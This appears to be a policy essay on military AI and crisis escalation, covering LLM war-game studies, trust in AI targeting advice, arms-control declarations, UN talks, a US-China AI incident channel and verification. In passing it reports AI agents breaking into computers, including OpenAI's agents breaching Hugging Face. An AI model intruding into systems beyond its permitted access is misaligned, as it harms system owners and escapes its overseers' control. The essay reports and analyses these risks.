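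The inconsistency of the answers may matter more than how aggressive they were. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so an officer who asked again might well get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An army can hardly learn a model's tendencies from experience if they change with the wording of the question and again with the next version.

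### People given AI advice

A model's advice matters only if people follow it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested whether they do, using a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), people tended to distrust the algorithm rather than defer to it, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage. They distrusted it less and considered its advice more thoughtfully when it explained its recommendations.

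The Australian Army Research Centre also ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and the results suggest that people may give no weight to an AI system's advice. West Point cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. These experiments make it hard to assume that officers will always follow an AI system's recommendations.

Distrust of a warning system is only sometimes a protection, though. An officer who doubts a false report of an attack may prevent a war. But if she is already convinced that the rival is about to strike, it is dangerous for her to doubt a correct report that nothing is happening. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust could be a useful safeguard in detecting missile attacks. That seems right for alarms, but a government would want its officers to believe an all-clear.

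Crisis games with human players can also test how people respond to a rival's AI. For CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers ran simulations in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience, and varied how much the players knew about the rival's use of AI. Jensen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and others compared language models with national security experts in a U.S.-China war game. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their answers.

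At an Atlantic Council workshop in Washington, held with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, participants considered a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They most favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and weapons such as lasers. They considered it politically unacceptable for NATO to stop the drones with the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

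The Atlantic Council concluded that a government's response to an attack depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether the attacker used AI. That is plausible when an attack has obviously happened. The conclusion is less helpful for a false alarm, where there is no damage to judge by, or a malfunction, which causes real damage that nobody intended. It also comes from a single workshop, and people who reject a nuclear response at a workshop in Washington might think differently if NATO were losing.

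### What experience can and cannot fix

Experience should help most with mistakes about a government's own systems. Operators who see enough false alarms will stop assuming that the rate is 0.2 per cent. Horowitz expects training, and a generation that has grown up with algorithms, to reduce automation bias. Officers who know a system well may also need less time to question it in a crisis. But each new model can undo some of this progress because operators have to learn how it behaves.

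Rivals can learn about each other's machines, but more slowly. Repeated encounters at sea may show how an uncrewed boat behaves, and a government that has seen several harmless malfunctions may react more calmly to the next. But it can't learn much about software that its rival keeps for wartime. Sabotage is even harder to learn about, because the attacker learns too and can switch methods once the defender recognises the old one.

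Other dangers would remain even if governments understood their weapons well. More experience won't slow a missile or hide a launcher that the enemy can find. Governments might even learn that striking first has a large advantage, which would make them more dangerous. They can reduce these risks by protecting their own forces, and perhaps by giving up some of the weapons that threaten their rivals' forces.

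Even when experience could correct a mistake, operators may act on the mistake first. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent, and give a 10 per cent chance to its being 2 per cent. After an alarm, they would be 72 per cent sure that an attack was coming and would advise a strike. If the government overruled them and no attack came, they would give the higher rate much more weight. After the next alarm, they would be only 46 per cent sure of an attack and would advise waiting. One false alarm would therefore be enough to correct the mistake, but only if the government ignored the operators' first advice to strike.

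## Agreements on military AI before a disaster

An officer who receives a false alarm needs a way to ask the other side what is happening. An earlier promise by both sides to avoid actions that look like an attack would help even more. Diplomats have been working on both measures for several years, without waiting for a catastrophe.

Governments usually can't tell whether a rival is keeping a promise about conduct, such as never letting software launch a nuclear missile. A hotline for managing accidents is easier to test, because each side soon learns whether the other answers, but it doesn't restrict what either side does.

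### Promises about conduct

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed its ten measures, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), though China and Russia had not. The declaration, reproduced with a commentary in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, does not ban any weapon. It says states "should take appropriate measures" to use military AI responsibly, but each state decides what is appropriate. Some of the measures are still useful, such as being able to switch off a system that starts behaving in unintended ways.

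Nobody inspects states' compliance with the declaration. The endorsing states planned three working groups, but Just Security reports that the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025. There is little evidence that the declaration changed anyone's conduct. Much of it resembled policies the Pentagon already had, and by January 2026 the Pentagon was telling officials that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

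In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had not committed to a similar promise, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. The Seoul promise covered actions critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision, which would include early warning, whereas Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision itself. This narrower scope may be why China could accept the Peru agreement, but it leaves out the risk that a leader will trust a faulty warning system.

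Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise, and neither was known to be planning an automatic launch system, so the promise probably didn't change what they were doing. But it gives both a simple rule that a later government would be embarrassed to break. Nuclear powers have been unwilling to go much further. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

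The Seoul meeting was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began. The third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced REAIM's *Pathways to Action*. Under this document, states would train operators before they use a system, test each system for defined uses, keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents. Advisory software should support human judgement rather than replace it. Measures between states include exchanging lessons, visiting each other's facilities and "considering crisis-communication arrangements". All of this is voluntary, with no inspections, and governments can withhold whatever they think national security requires.

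Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the declaration on the day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan. More than 60 states had endorsed the Seoul text. RSIS reports that the United States and China both endorsed the first summit's document, the United States but not China endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third.

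The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones bound by them. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. A Chinese commentator quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes China's absence to principles such as "responsible use" being too vague, which is almost the opposite reason.

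Support may have fallen because the promises became more specific, but relations between Washington and its allies were also getting worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that countries unsure of where they stand with the great powers find it hard to sign statements those powers might oppose. One summit is not enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

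### The UN talks

Only the UN talks on autonomous weapons have a realistic chance of producing a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers. Any of the convention's 128 member states can block a decision.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

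Delegates at UN talks gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president says in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the delegates settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". For now, only the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. These laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.

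Campaigners rightly called this result watered down, but it goes further than the previous review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes a mandate to "consider proposals" over ten days in 2022, if there was money for the meetings. By 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument. In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

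The votes of other states have not changed the main opponents' positions. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations in 2021, and three of those four opposed binding rules five years later. The supporters could leave the UN framework and write their own treaty, as Canada and its partners did with mines, but most of the leading makers of autonomous weapons would stay out. A treaty might still make such weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, but the countries that have left the mine treaty since 2025 show that these pressures have little effect on a government that expects an invasion.

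Delay could also make an agreement harder to reach. Activists cited in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. They may be widespread by 2028, and more armies would then have units, suppliers and budgets to protect.

### A line for accidents

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese version, which is almost the same but calls the technology AI. The two governments also established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

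Neither version defines an incident or gives a date for the channel to open. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that the governments were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command.

For the planned US-China AI incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, the analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. He suggests an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the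 example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

These are mostly accidents with civilian AI. A naval drone firing on a patrol boat might not count, and an admiral might not let the people running the channel discuss it. The idea also came after some experience of failure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the summit, which probably made the danger easier to explain to two presidents.

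A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an AI crisis. The American and Soviet navies had such a habit. They met every year, whether or not anything had gone badly wrong.

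Even a prompt answer may not convince the other side. The overconfident operators, for example, believe after an alarm that there is an 83 per cent chance of an attack, and their government strikes above 60 per cent. If the rival telephones to say it has launched nothing, their estimate should hardly change, because an attacker would say the same. But if the rival offers live pictures of its missile fields that only one attacker in five could fake, the estimate falls to 49 per cent and the government waits. So the two sides would benefit from agreeing in advance on what evidence they could show each other.

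| Instrument | What it rules out | Who has joined | How states check | Known effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No specific use | 54 states by March 2024, without China or Russia | No checks | None clear; process stopped in 2025 |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nuclear launch decisions by AI | United States and China | No checks | None visible |
| REAIM document, 2026 | No specific use | 45 states, without the United States or China | Each state checks itself | None reported |
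| UN talks, to 2028 | Nothing yet | 128 states in the convention | Undecided | None yet |
| US–China channel, 2026 | Nothing, since it carries warnings | United States and China | Whether the other side warns and answers | Still under construction in mid-November |

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. It could, for example, require uncrewed ships and aircraft to keep a minimum distance from the other side's vessels, and require their owners to report any malfunction within a day. Officers from both navies would meet each year to review the reports.

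The main difficulty is that a navy could order its drones to harass a rival and then blame the software. But a rule about distance applies whatever the cause, as the 1972 rules did. Officers can also check the navy's excuses against the record of encounters. Suppose a navy says its drones break the rule by accident once in 1,000 encounters, but they break it five times in 500. If the claimed rate were true and the faults were independent, the chance of five or more violations would be about 1 in 6,000. Either the drones are much less reliable than the navy says or somebody is giving orders, and the rival has good reason to complain in both cases.

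Underwater drones would be harder to include. They are among the most worrying machines for deterrence because they might follow missile submarines, but navies go to great lengths to keep their underwater operations secret. The United States insisted on leaving submarine encounters out of the 1972 agreement and might do so again.

Sharing incident reports could also shorten the learning lag, though more easily among allies than between rivals. If six allies use the same program and each has 500 clean uses in similar conditions, none can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 200 on its own. Together they have 3,000 clean uses, enough to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. Rivals use different programs, so they can't pool their records this way, but they could still warn each other about kinds of failure, such as software that mistakes a rescue helicopter for an attacking one. A government may fear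 that an enemy would learn from such a warning how to fool its software. It could report only faults it has already fixed, though its warnings would then come later.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Governments could also share what they know about safety, perhaps in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race in which the leader gives the laggard some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Because the leader has already tested the technology it shares, the laggard doesn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes.

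Paying the rival not to race would not work as well as sharing discoveries with it. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and pays its rival each year not to race. After five years the rival is six years behind and no longer a threat, so the leader stops paying. The rival can foresee this and refuses the deal. A large payment at the start would not work either, because the leader knows the rival could take the money and race anyway. If the leader instead shares discoveries each year, the rival stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal.

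Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind can't force the leader to share.

Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build the bomb, and nine have. Stafford and Trager think the help mattered in cases such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they accept that alliances also limited the number of nuclear states. India's 1974 test showed the risk of such help, since India had received materials for peaceful use.

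This risk is greater with military AI because knowledge that makes a system safer often also improves its performance. For example, a method that keeps targeting software from failing in fog also makes the weapon more effective in fog.

The best reply is to share things that limit a weapon without improving it. In the early 1960s American officials openly described their new electronic locks for nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. A Soviet lock made an unauthorised launch less likely without making Soviet missiles more accurate. Methods for testing whether an operator can stop a drone, or for keeping an AI model away from launch systems, seem similar. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could be a modest start, although he mentioned no restraint in return.

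Cheating is another problem. Stafford and Trager show that a bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, and point out that a leader often can't profit from a discovery while hiding it. That is true of a company with a product to sell, but less so of an air force, which may value a weapon precisely because it is secret.

### Costly signals of restraint

A government that intends to be restrained may still struggle to convince others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. It considers an extreme case, in which rivals fear that AI will give the United States enough power to do this, and might start a war to stop it from gaining that power. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but rivals could act on the fear anyway.

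An aggressive government can also promise restraint, so a credible signal requires some sacrifice, and the kind of sacrifice matters. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 40 units worse off. A restrained government has no wish to attack later, while an aggressive one expects to gain 100 units by attacking once it is strong enough. If spending money now would prevent the war, the restrained government would spend up to 40 units, and the aggressive one would spend up to 140 because it would also preserve its chance to attack. The rival therefore can't tell from the spending which government it faces.

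A penalty of more than 100 that falls only on a government that attacks would work much better. The restrained government loses nothing, and the aggressive one has no reason to attack. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It could use them remotely for ordinary work, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement.

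An agreement faces two big obstacles. First, if AI multiplied the gain from attacking by ten, a penalty that looks enormous today would no longer deter anyone. Second, leaders change, so one president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do, as the fate of the Political Declaration suggests. A very powerful country might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such an agreement now.

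Their main reply is that a signal doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a rival would go to war if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of coming under such a threat. Suppose it also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI could give a country that much power, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get there first and an 80 per cent chance that it would then abuse its position. The product is about 34 per cent. If a signal halved the 80 per cent figure, the total would fall to 17 per cent and the rival would not go to war.

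Countries gain less by breaking promises about ordinary military AI, so weaker signals might be enough. Patell and Guest suggest reducing the secrecy around weapons developed with AI, giving Congress more say before a first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow. Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, a rival might conclude that it had just invented a frightening new weapon.

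### Checking software

Most of these proposals would be easier with better verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example of effective verification. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can show in the same way that an AI model will behave safely. Researchers are studying what happens inside such models, but their methods can't yet settle a dispute between experts, let alone between governments.

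A rival would also have to believe that the systems it can see lack some dangerous ability and that there are no hidden ones. Checking for hidden systems could mean searching for secret data centres. A model might also change after passing inspection, because engineers with its underlying files can remove its safeguards quite cheaply.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers should help develop verification tools, and that the time for full arms control may not have come. They see confidence-building measures as a nearer step. That seems right for software, but it is too pessimistic about the hardware and how it is used, since governments can already count drones, measure how close a ship came and see whether a bomber has people on board.

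Existing techniques could also make an incident easier to investigate. A computer can reduce a long file to a short code, called a hash, that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A navy could give its rival the hash of each day's drone logs without revealing their contents. After an accident, it could release the relevant log, and the rival could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it since. This wouldn't prove that the log was accurate when the navy made it, or that the software was safe. But a navy that wanted to lie about an accident would have to falsify its records before handing over that day's hash, which is much harder than inventing an explanation a week later.
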